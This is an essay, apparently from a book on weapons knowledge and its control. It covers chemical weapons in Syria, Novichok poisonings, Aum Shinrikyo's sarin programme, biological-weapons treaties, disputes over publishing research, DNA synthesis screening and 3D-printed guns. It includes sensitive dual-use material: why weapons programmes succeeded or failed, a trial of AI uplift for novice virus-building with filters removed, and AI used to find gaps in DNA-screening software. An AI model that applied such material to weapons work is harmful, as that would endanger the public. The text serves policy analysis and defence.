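Syria joined the ban under threat of American air strikes. In August 2013, a sarin attack on Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, killed an estimated 1,400 people. Bashar al-Assad's government blamed rebels but, under American and Russian pressure, agreed to give up its chemical weapons and so avoided the strikes, as L'Orient Today's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials* (2026) recounts. In 2014, other countries shipped out about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals and destroyed them.

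Inspectors could certify only the destruction of what Syria had declared. Al-Bab's *OPCW chief meets Syrian leader* (2025) notes that people on social media wrongly took the certificate to mean that the country had no chemical weapons left. Syrian forces kept using them. OPCW investigators attributed three attacks on the village of Latamenah in March 2017 to the Syrian air force. The government used sarin in Khan Shaykhun the next month, and there was a chlorine attack on Douma in April 2018. The United States responded to both the Khan Shaykhun and Douma attacks with air strikes, according to Flatoff's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (2026).

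The OPCW's members responded slowly. In 2018 they voted to let its staff name the perpetrators of attacks in Syria, which had been outside the staff's mandate. In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and resolve the gaps in its declaration, and Syria did neither. In April 2021 members suspended Syria's rights to vote, to stand for election to the council and to hold office in the organisation, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW votes to suspend Syria's rights* explains. No member had lost its vote before. But losing these rights mattered little to Syria's ruler, who was trying to survive a civil war, especially since he had Russian protection.

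The threat of air strikes in 2013 therefore achieved more than the later penalties. It led to the removal of a very large stockpile that the government or its enemies might otherwise have used, but Assad still had hidden munitions, the knowledge to make more and his reasons for wanting chemical weapons. Chlorine also remained easy to get, since no government can ban a chemical that cities need to clean their water.

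Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and his successors invited the inspectors to search. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), Syria had declared 26 locations, but more than 100 others may have been involved in the programme. Inspectors had raised 26 problems with the original declaration since 2014, and 19 were still unresolved in May 2026. That month they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. The United Nations disarmament chief told the Security Council that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta.

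Even a willing government has found the work difficult. Former programme staff told inspectors about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo, but the cylinders were gone when the team arrived in January 2026. Syrian officials said somebody had removed them a month earlier and a scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. In March, the war in Iran forced inspectors to leave Syria. Israel had also bombed suspected chemical weapons sites in Syria after Assad fell, to keep the contents from extremists. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW told Flatoff's magazine that those strikes had complicated the search and that he did not expect a completely accurate declaration.

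OPCW members restored Syria's voting rights by consensus on 9 July 2026 (Taha, 2026, *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*). In August, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs found in May, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014. They identified more suspected equipment in early November, according to the Syrian state news agency (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*). Later that month, a Syrian minister announced the destruction of a first chemical missile.

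People from Syria's old chemical weapons programme are harder to account for than its bombs. Randa Slim of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, worries that former officials may still have access to materials or information, according to Army Times' *Hidden chemical weapons sites emerge in Syria amid fragile security transition* (2026). The search also needs foreign money, because Syria lacks the funds and expertise to do it alone. But Koblentz warns in *Chemical Security Is National Security* (2026) that the United States has halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

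### Poisons that were not on the lists

Soviet chemists secretly developed the nerve agents known as Novichok. One of them revealed the programme in 1992, and technical details later appeared in print, but the Convention's lists did not name the agents. Western governments preferred not to draw attention to them. Leaked cables from 2009 show that the State Department told its diplomats to avoid discussing the subject.

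In March 2018 somebody used a Novichok agent against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury. He and his daughter survived. Dawn Sturgess, who had no connection with him, died that July after handling a discarded bottle of the poison in nearby Amesbury. The OPCW's laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the substance. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and a public inquiry concluded in December 2025 that President Putin must have authorised the operation. Russia denies involvement and sent the OPCW another note on the case in February 2026.

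In November 2019 members agreed to add Novichok agents to Schedule 1, their first change to the lists, which took effect in June 2020. Readers can use an official list to judge which published claims to take seriously, a drawback similar to that of the American government's lawsuit against *The Progressive*. But unless governments name a chemical, they can't require companies to declare it, and customs officers can't look for it. Staying silent would also have protected little once an assassin had used a Novichok agent in public.

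In August 2020, only months after the list was expanded, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related agent that the additions did not cover. He recovered but died in a Russian prison in 2024. In February 2026 Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden said that samples from his body contained a lethal toxin first found in a frog. Fernando Arias, then the OPCW's director-general, replied that any chemical used to kill through its toxic properties is a chemical weapon, whether it comes from an animal or a laboratory.

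The definition by purpose therefore covered both Navalny cases, since prosecuting a poisoner would not depend on whether the poison was listed. But it did not lead to a prosecution. Russia has denied responsibility and keeps the suspects in the Skripal case out of prosecutors' reach. Other governments have imposed sanctions and expelled diplomats, and in 2023 Russia failed to win re-election to the Executive Council. These penalties may discourage another poisoning, but they have not led Russia to admit to a programme or open one to inspectors.

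### Ukraine and the limits of the inspectorate

The fighting in Ukraine has tested a different rule, the Convention's ban on using tear gas as a method of warfare. Police may still use it against rioters. One reason for the ban is that soldiers under a cloud of gas cannot tell whether it is tear gas or something deadlier, and may retaliate in kind. Another is that armies can use tear gas to drive people out of shelter and into gunfire.

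OPCW teams have made three visits at Ukraine's request and confirmed the presence of CS, a common type of tear gas, in several samples from the battlefield. They did not say who had used it, because their power to name perpetrators applies only to Syria. Extending that power to another country would take a decision by the members. Dutch and German intelligence agencies have accused Russia of widespread use of chemical agents, including chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. Russia makes the same accusation against Ukraine. *Россия ждет реакции ОЗХО на нарушения Украиной конвенции о запрещении химоружия* (Aleshin, 2026), an article on Russian state television's website, reports that Russia cites incidents in January and April 2026. The OPCW has not confirmed Russia's claim. Russia asked the OPCW for a technical visit in July 2025, and the two were still discussing legal and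 technical questions in March 2026.

The inspectorate has even less information to work with in Sudan, where the allegations concern the civil war. Arias told the Executive Council that he had received no sufficiently substantiated request for further action and could not act on his own initiative. In each of these places, the inspectors have enough chemical knowledge but need access and a mandate, which depend on governments that may be allied with the accused.

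### Aum Shinrikyo

Private groups hold no seat at the chemical weapons watchdog in The Hague, so they can't be punished by losing one. The best evidence of what such a group can do with a known recipe comes from Aum Shinrikyo, the well-funded Japanese sect that Bostrom mentioned. In *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), Danzig, Sageman and Leighton examined how the sect developed its weapons. They drew on interviews with key members, some of them on death row, according to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

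The sect had thousands of followers, some with advanced scientific training, and by some estimates assets of up to a billion dollars. A trained organic chemist led its chemical programme, which began in earnest in 1993. The programme is commonly estimated to have cost around $30 million and had a staff of about a hundred. Within roughly a year, the chemists could make sarin in a laboratory. The leaders wanted far more and built a factory intended to produce about 70 tonnes.

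The factory never worked properly. Leaks injured workers, and neighbours complained about the smell. An early attempt to assassinate the leader of a rival religious group failed and poisoned one of the attackers. In June 1994 members released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, near the homes of judges hearing a case against the sect. Eight people eventually died. The police at first suspected a local man whose wife was among the victims.

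In January 1995 a newspaper reported that investigators had found traces of sarin near the sect's compound. The sect's leaders then had most of their stock destroyed. That March, expecting a police raid, they had a new batch made in a hurry. It was impure, and the sect released it on the Tokyo underground by a crude method. Thirteen people died and more than 5,500 were injured, according to *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 2016). Many of the injuries were minor.

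Aum's biological programme went worse. The sect worked for years on botulinum toxin and anthrax and tried several times to spread them, but caused no known deaths. In remarks reported in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig explained that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", whereas a properly trained chemist can follow the recipe. Aum's chemist joined with the tacit knowledge needed for laboratory work, but nobody in the sect had run a plant that made tonnes of a lethal liquid.

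The chance that an attempt succeeds, *q* in the earlier formula, thus depends heavily on what counts as success. For Aum, *q* was fairly high for an attack that would kill several people and low for one that would kill thousands. The second edition of *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) concentrates on the production difficulties that explain much of this gap. However, Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, concluded from the group's biological work that failure did not discourage it.

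People have drawn opposite conclusions from this history. According to *CBRN Annotated Bib*, a survey of older writing on terrorism with such weapons, those who discount the threat point out that a rich group with scientists struggled. Others stress that the group still killed people. This is a single, unusual case. The leaders were impatient, kept changing plans and chose staff partly for loyalty, so a more disciplined group might do better with less money.

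Aum also had advantages that a similar group would not have today. Japan had no law against making sarin until a month after the Tokyo attack, the police were reluctant to investigate a religious organisation, and the Convention was not yet in force. The sect could buy ingredients in bulk through its own companies. Member states must now outlaw private chemical weapons and control trade in listed chemicals, so a similar group would have to evade suppliers and customs officers as well as solve its technical problems. Aum's history shows roughly what a wealthy group could achieve with a public recipe and very little monitoring.

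*A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) notes that after the Tokyo attack, several American politicians and scholars predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with such weapons within five or ten years. No private group has since carried out a chemical attack on the scale they feared. The Islamic State used chlorine and mustard gas in Iraq and Syria, but it controlled cities, factories and a university, which made it more like a government than a hidden cell. Most violent groups may simply prefer guns and explosives, which are easier to get and more reliable, so the absence of a larger attack does not prove that the technical obstacles are high.

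### AI and new toxic molecules

In 2022 researchers at an American drug-discovery company reported that their software had proposed about 40,000 potentially lethal molecules in less than six hours. These included known nerve agents and many new compounds that the software predicted would be more toxic. The researchers had prepared the demonstration for a Swiss conference on threats from new technology. They did not make any of the molecules, so nobody knows how many would have been as poisonous as predicted, or stable enough to use.

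A lack of new poisons has never been the main obstacle to making chemical weapons. Aum struggled to produce and spread an agent that chemists had known for over half a century, and a list of thousands more would not have solved those problems. Novel molecules are more useful to a government or a skilled assassin who wants to avoid detection. The ban covers them as soon as somebody makes them for use as weapons, but they are on no schedule, and laboratories may lack the reference data to identify them.

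Software that plans how to make a molecule, and machines that carry out the plan, could do more to help someone with a recipe make a weapon. The OPCW's scientific advisers held a workshop on AI in June 2022, and the organisation hosted a conference with Morocco in October 2024. A group of 15 experts then studied the subject during 2025. Their report, OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), finds that AI tools already speed up the search for workable production routes and could reduce the time and expertise needed to misuse chemistry. It also describes automated laboratories that customers can operate remotely. These laboratories, which resemble the turnkey machine at the end of Collins's account of tacit knowledge, are still mostly in advanced research centres but are becoming cheaper and easier to buy.

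The experts made 16 recommendations. They want the OPCW to follow these laboratories closely, hire data scientists and use AI to look for inconsistencies in declarations, with people checking the results. They also propose a list of warning signs for national authorities, such as unusual patterns of queries on chemical-planning platforms. Many of the recommendations would improve the OPCW's work whether or not AI makes attacks easier. When Arias presented the report in March 2026, the organisation's scientific board had not yet formally adopted it.

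The experts suggest using AI to map the chemicals around known agents and find new ways of making them, especially from uncontrolled ingredients. Inspectors could use such a map to update the lists and their detectors before an attack, but anyone who stole it could use it to choose which chemicals to make and how. Hackers regularly target the OPCW, which blocked more than 17,000 suspicious emails between its October 2025 and March 2026 council sessions, so keeping unpublished results secret would be very important.

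The recommendations for companies that sell chemical-planning software are mild. The OPCW would keep a list of vendors, particularly those that give people access without checking who they are, and tell them about the risks. It has no power to license software companies, so national governments would have to make any binding rules. Governments would have more control over automated laboratories, whose owners can check customers and refuse orders, than over software that has already been downloaded.

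## Pathogens: published research, gene synthesis and AI help

Unlike a nerve agent, a contagious disease can spread far beyond the people first exposed to it. Someone making a dangerous pathogen might therefore need only a small amount, and nothing like the sarin factory that Aum Shinrikyo failed to run. This makes individuals a greater concern with pathogens than with any other weapon.

The best-known recent attack probably came from an insider. In 2001 somebody posted anthrax spores to American politicians and news organisations, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at a US Army laboratory and killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A 2011 review found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker already had the skill and the material,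 and published research made little difference.

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins in types and amounts that have no peaceful or protective justification. Like the later chemical treaty, the Convention defines a weapon by its purpose. It has 189 members but no inspection body (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*).

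Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have agreed to exchange yearly reports about their laboratories and unusual outbreaks, but many don't send them. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine, and the council voted down its proposal for an inquiry.

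Inspectors would have a harder job with pathogens than with nuclear material, because bacteria multiply and a government that has destroyed its stockpile can regrow it from a few hidden vials. Diplomats nevertheless spent 1995 to 2001 drafting a protocol with compulsory declarations and visits. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that the visits would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. Supporters replied that some openness was better than none, but the negotiations collapsed.

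By then it was well known that a treaty member could cheat on a large scale. The Soviet Union helped to write the treaty and then greatly expanded its weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the programme was inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation founded in the early 1970s. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, which some Western scientists found plausible. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, and President Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

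The Soviet case is strong evidence that a treaty without monitoring cannot restrain a determined government. We can learn little from it about the effects of publishing research, because the Soviet state paid for its own research and kept it secret. The case also illustrates how suspicion undermines a treaty. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, but Ken Alibek, a Biopreparat official who later emigrated, recalled that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too, and the treaty had no inspections that could have shown them otherwise.

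### The talks in 2026

In 2022 the members set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. Its seven topics include verification, scientific developments and help for countries that suffer an attack (CBW Events, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group*, 2026). The group's next-to-last session, in August 2026, ended with only a procedural report, and its secretariat sent out a seventh revision of the draft recommendations the following week (CBW Events, *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections*, 2026).

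Delegates made progress on a body to review new science, including how often it would report. They still disagreed sharply on trade. Some governments want easier access to biological materials and equipment for peaceful use, while others want to keep the right to refuse exports that might help a weapons programme. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) noted that the group had only five negotiating days left before it reports to a review conference in 2027.

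Those last days began on 7 December 2026. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates in a video message that the treaty still has no means of verifying compliance and no permanent body to assess science. President Trump had promised the General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the treaty with an AI verification system. Software might spot odd patterns in trade records or scientific papers, but someone would still have to enter the suspect building. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, dismisses calls for an international agreement on the use of AI to make biological weapons as "disconnected from reality".

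To reach lone builders, governments have tried two other methods, limiting what scientists publish and controlling the DNA that laboratories buy.

### Disputes over publication

In October 2005 American scientists announced they had reconstructed the influenza virus that killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919. *Science* published the reconstruction and *Nature* published the last part of the genome. Shortly beforehand, officials had asked the new National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to look at the papers, and the board supported publication.

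Bill Joy and Ray Kurzweil had disagreed five years earlier about giving up whole fields of research, but they wrote jointly in the *New York Times* that publishing the genome was "extremely foolish". They thought it more dangerous than publishing the design of an atomic bomb, because a virus requires no plutonium. They wanted scientists to agree internationally to limit such publications. The American government chose to control the virus instead of the paper, and that month added the reconstructed virus to its list of "select agents", organisms and toxins that nobody may possess without official authorisation.

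Six years later, in December 2011, the same board did ask for restrictions. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had each produced bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people. The board asked *Science* and *Nature* to print the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. Influenza researchers agreed to pause such experiments, and the pause ended up lasting a year. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication, partly because officials saw no practical way to give the details only to people who needed them. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions and backed Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Both appeared in full within months.

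The dispute over bird flu changed the rules for funding research more than the rules for publishing it, and the new rules apply before there is anything to publish. In March 2012 the United States introduced a policy for reviewing "dual use research of concern" before and during the work. In 2014 it stopped paying for some experiments that might make influenza and certain coronaviruses more dangerous, and in 2017 it resumed funding under a new review process.

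The Dutch government told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his manuscript to an American journal. He applied under protest and received one. A court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeal court later set the ruling aside on procedural grounds. The government argued that the usual exemption for public information and basic research did not cover an author about to make new information public. If other governments took the same view, export controls could apply to publication itself.

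In January 2018 the journal *PLOS ONE* published a paper by David Evans and colleagues at the University of Alberta, who had synthesised horsepox, an extinct or nearly extinct relative of smallpox, using DNA ordered from a commercial supplier. They hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. Critics, including the biosecurity scholar Gregory Koblentz, objected that the work made it easier to recreate smallpox, which officially survives in only two laboratories. Two other journals had rejected the paper, but a *PLOS ONE* committee considered the risk and decided that the benefits were greater. The United States had already made unauthorised synthesis of smallpox a crime in 2004, with a minimum sentence of 25 years, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). No comparable rule followed the horsepox paper.

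The journals' decisions show a weakness of leaving the choice to editors. If several editors judge a paper independently, the most permissive one decides whether it appears. Researchers have also usually described the work at conferences before an editor sees the manuscript.

The warning about mirror-image bacteria came much earlier in the technology's development. Many of the molecules in living things can have a left-handed or right-handed form, and all known life uses the same ones. In December 2024, 38 scientists wrote in *Science* that nobody should create bacteria built from the opposite forms unless strong evidence showed them to be safe. Immune systems might fail to recognise such bacteria, and the viruses and microbes that normally limit bacteria might not attack them. The scientists thought making one was at least ten years away. Some of them had worked towards mirror cells, including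 Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who gave up that work.

Scientists then debated the proposal at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. These recommendations are not binding. Scientists widely agreed that nobody should make a whole mirror organism, but agreed much less about the earlier point at which research should stop. Single mirror molecules could become useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and some researchers do not want to lose the tools for making them.

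This is close to what Joy meant by relinquishment. It has a better chance than most such proposals because there is no method to copy yet, nobody has a large investment to protect, and a mirror bacterium would be as dangerous to its maker as to anyone else. The people who proposed it faced the difficulty Bostrom imagined for Leo Szilard, since they had to explain a danger in order to ask others to avoid it. They published a technical report of about 300 pages because they judged that the scientists best placed to cause an accident needed to know, and that a malicious reader would still be many years from a working organism.

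Researchers have also tried publishing a result while restricting the details. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that it had used AI to find weaknesses in the software that DNA suppliers use to check orders. The team had told the software's makers first so that they could fix much of the problem. It gave the sensitive data to a non-profit that decides which researchers may see them. Security specialists have long handled software flaws in a similar way. This approach works best when a defender can repair the flaw, as here, and offers less protection when the finding concerns a pathogen that has no vaccine.

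### How much skill the work takes

Joy and Kurzweil assumed that a genome was nearly the whole design of a weapon. Several social scientists who studied real laboratories disagreed.

In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley drew on interviews with former Soviet and American weapons scientists to conclude that tacit knowledge and good management mattered more than access to information or equipment. The Soviet programme needed years to move production of an anthrax weapon from one plant to another, even though the new plant had the written instructions and some experienced staff from the old one. Secrecy also hindered the work, because scientists who could not talk to one another repeated each other's mistakes.

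In 2002, scientists in New York announced that they had synthesised poliovirus. One of them, Eckard Wimmer, told the *New York Times* that the work was a warning that terrorists could make biological weapons without a natural sample. Kathleen Vogel reported in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013) that an essential part of the work depended on skills that members of the laboratory had learned from one another over years, and that this part sometimes failed even for them. She criticised American intelligence analysts for tracking what technology made possible while neglecting who could use it.

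James Revill and Catherine Jefferson took a more cautious position in *Tacit Knowledge and the Biological Weapons Regime* (2014). They agreed that skill remained an obstacle but did not treat it as permanent. They wanted the treaty's reviews of science to examine how people acquire skills and whether new tools reduce the need for them, as well as what researchers have discovered.

People who think the obstacle is shrinking point to kits that replace difficult steps, companies that do laboratory work to order, and robots that carry out procedures from written instructions. The year after the poliovirus paper, another American team took two weeks to assemble a smaller virus that infects only bacteria. Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey, writing for the research organisation RAND in 2025, argued that assessments of AI rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier, because people can put much of it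 into words and an AI model can then explain it.

The history of state programmes cannot settle this question. Most of the programmes that Ouagrham-Gormley studied ended before laboratories could order genes online, and they tried to make weapons in bulk, which an individual might not need to do. But a paper reporting that experts found something easy is also poor evidence of what beginners can do, which is better tested by observing beginners in a laboratory.

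### A trial with 153 novices

In the summer of 2025, a research group called Active Site randomly divided 153 people with very little laboratory experience into two groups (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). One group could use the internet but not AI tools. The other could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

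Over eight weeks, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Their only training was in safety and, beforehand, in how to use AI. They had to work out for themselves how to do five tasks that stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used a harmless virus and split the work into separate exercises. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks of growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

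| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three central tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

AI therefore made no significant difference to the main measure, but there were signs of a smaller benefit. People with AI successfully grew cells about six days sooner, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

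The result is weaker evidence of safety than the headline suggests, because so few people in either group finished. If one more person with AI had succeeded, the two groups would have been almost level. Hong and colleagues calculated that even if AI had doubled the odds of completing the central tasks, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. Experts and experienced forecasters had overestimated both the novices' success rates and the benefit of AI, predicting that 27% would succeed with AI and 12% without it.

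These results give some support to both sides of the argument about skill. More than nine in ten people failed despite having a stocked laboratory, free materials and eight weeks, none of which a secret builder could count on. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any AI model, which fits Collins's observation that people have to see some skills performed to learn them. Yet over half of those without AI learned to grow human cells, a task the researchers had expected to depend on a teacher.

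The trial cannot show what newer models would do. Most of the models used date from the first half of 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5 became available only in the trial's last weeks. The AI group did badly at assembling DNA partly because the models gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Later models make fewer such mistakes, and people have become more experienced at using AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, or of what AI could do when connected to automated equipment. They also did not test whether anyone could obtain the materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, so a real attempt would have been harder in those respects.

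Other evaluations have found larger effects on work done at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on a set of biology tests from about 5% to over 17%, but made no clear difference to long written answers on virology. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that changes suggested by GPT-5 had made one routine procedure for copying DNA 79 times as efficient, with trained scientists doing the laboratory work. So the models already help with planning, and they can help experts in the laboratory. It is unknown how much current models help beginners there, and only another trial could measure it.

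AI could also raise the risk by leading more people to try, even if it did not make success much more likely. Hong and colleagues found that participants with AI were more likely to start the tasks. These were paid volunteers doing harmless work, so this is only a hint that AI may encourage attempts by people who would once have been too confused to begin.

### Screening orders for DNA

Most laboratories order their genes from companies, which manufacture the DNA from a submitted sequence and ship it. A company can refuse an order even if the sequence is in a public database. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, call this stage the most important chokepoint in the field.

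Screening software compares the ordered sequence with sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins, and a person looks at any close match. The company also checks whether the customer is who they claim to be and has a legitimate reason to want the material. It can then fill the order, refuse it or report it to the police.

Companies began screening DNA orders voluntarily after the poliovirus synthesis and the anthrax letters. In 2006 *The Guardian* reported that one of its journalists had bought a short, harmless piece of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a house in London. That summer seven firms formed a consortium, partly to prevent misuse and partly to head off laws they thought clumsy. Human reviewers were expensive to keep as the price of DNA fell, and in 2009 two large manufacturers proposed a cheaper, fully automatic check against a fixed list. They withdrew it after critics called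 it less effective, as Epstein and colleagues recount. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, founded that November, still sets a common standard for its members.

The American government issued voluntary guidance on screening gene synthesis orders in 2010. In 2024 it required federally funded scientists to buy only from suppliers that screen their orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the 2024 framework within 90 days, which left suppliers unsure what to follow. The replacement came 15 months late, on 5 November 2026.

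The new policy is stricter. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that federally funded scientists must buy from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must use software tested by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA inside a laboratory, may run only jobs that approved software has authorised, with limited exceptions. A scientist who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

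The rule's main gap is that it applies only to people who take federal money. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, an estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Private companies and individuals can still buy from suppliers that do not screen. A malicious buyer is unlikely to apply for a government grant, so the rule affects one only if suppliers decide to screen every customer. Many large suppliers already do, but suppliers that skip screening have lower costs.

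Experts quoted in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of a report in *Science*, welcomed the policy but pointed out other weaknesses. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the policy does not cover benchtop machines already in use, although it encourages manufacturers to buy them back. She also noted that synthesis is only one route to a dangerous pathogen. Drew Endy of Stanford doubted that NIST would have enough money to do so much work so quickly. A later president could also withdraw the policy.

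### Laws that would cover every customer

Only legislation can bind the rest of the American market. On 29 January 2026, Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill with Senator Amy Klobuchar that would direct the Commerce Department to require all gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers (Bergeson and Hutton, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, 2026). The bill's text describes screening as a stopgap while the government develops a broader system (Senator Cotton's office, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act*). A House bill followed on 31 August and went to committee (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10197 (119th)*, 2026). Congress has passed neither bill, and both will lapse when its term ends in January 2027 unless it acts first.

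The bills have unusual support. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined Nobel laureates and American DNA manufacturers in signing an open letter that called for compulsory screening (FAI, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). A letter from Senator Ossoff's office (2026) quotes the open letter's warning of "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons will erode. The signatories have their own interests in a law, which would put the same costs on the manufacturers' cheaper competitors and place some of the burden of preventing misuse on DNA suppliers instead of AI companies. These interests don't make the argument wrong, since a check on physical DNA works whether the buyer learned from an AI model, a textbook or a colleague.

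Other governments are at different stages:

| Place | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Compulsory screening, with fines of up to 5% of worldwide revenue | Proposed December 2025; adoption expected in 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Guidance for suppliers and customers | Published October 2024; voluntary |
| New Zealand | Compulsory screening in a wider gene technology bill | Stalled |
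| China and India | No national screening policy | Some large Chinese suppliers screen voluntarily |

Mehta and Hopkins, who compiled these measures, think American law could affect suppliers well beyond the United States. American customers buy 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, and foreign suppliers would have to screen in order to sell to them. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that this could reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide. Screening for the other half would still depend on foreign laws or suppliers' goodwill. They also warn that lists of known dangerous sequences may become outdated as AI makes it easier to design new ones, so regulators need to keep testing the screening software.

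Sentinel Bio, a foundation that funds biosecurity work, wants by 2030 to have more than 80% of suppliers screening both orders and customers, and 90% recognising dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad and colleagues, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, 2026). It also wants governments and companies to limit what they reveal so that attackers can't learn which suppliers are lax. Rival governments need openness to trust each other's compliance, but uncertainty about which suppliers screen may deter someone trying to buy a pathogen.

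## Printed guns: when the file is most of what a person needs

A 3D printer builds objects layer by layer from a digital model. Most owners make toys, spare parts or prototypes, but the same machine can make a gun or some of its parts. Because the printer follows the file, its owner needs much less skill than a gunsmith. Some printers now cost only a few hundred dollars, and the number worldwide has grown from an estimated 30,000 in 2012 to over 3 million, according to *First-of-its-kind law in New York* (Lieb, 2026). Joy feared what individuals could do without large facilities or rare materials. Printed guns come closer to that fear than any other weapon people have actually made, though each one can do far less damage than he had in mind.

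Crime statistics often mix several kinds of homemade gun. In a fully printed gun, nearly every part comes from the printer. A hybrid combines printed parts with factory-made ones. A kit gun is sold as unfinished pieces that the buyer completes at home, and it usually has no printed parts. People call any of these a "ghost gun" if it lacks a serial number, which police need to trace a gun to its first sale.

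### The fight over one company's files

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group led by a law student named Cody Wilson, posted files for a single-shot pistol that a 3D printer could make almost entirely. Within days the State Department, which then ran the export controls on guns, told the group to take them down. Foreigners could download the files, so posting them might count as exporting without a licence. Defense Distributed complied, but people had already downloaded the files about 100,000 times, and some put copies on file-sharing sites that the department did not control.

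The group sued in 2015, arguing that the files were speech and that the government could not require a licence before publication. In 2016 an appeals court refused to suspend the rules while the case continued. Much like Judge Warren in the *Progressive* case, it reasoned that temporary permission to publish would in practice be permanent. The argument was weaker this time because copies were already easy to find.

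The Trump administration settled in June 2018, agreeing to let the group publish and to pay nearly $40,000 of the group's legal costs. The files went back up in late July, but several states sued, and on 31 July a federal judge in Seattle blocked the permission. He ruled the next year that the State Department had acted unlawfully, partly because it had not properly explained why it changed its position.

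New Jersey acted separately. According to the court's opinion in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause, 2026), the company took the files off its website after the state's attorney general threatened to sue in July 2018, and mailed them to customers on memory drives instead. That November New Jersey made it a crime to give such files to anyone in the state who was not a licensed manufacturer. The company resumed online distribution in 2020 but began screening visitors. It now refuses people outside the United States and people in New Jersey who lack a federal firearms licence.

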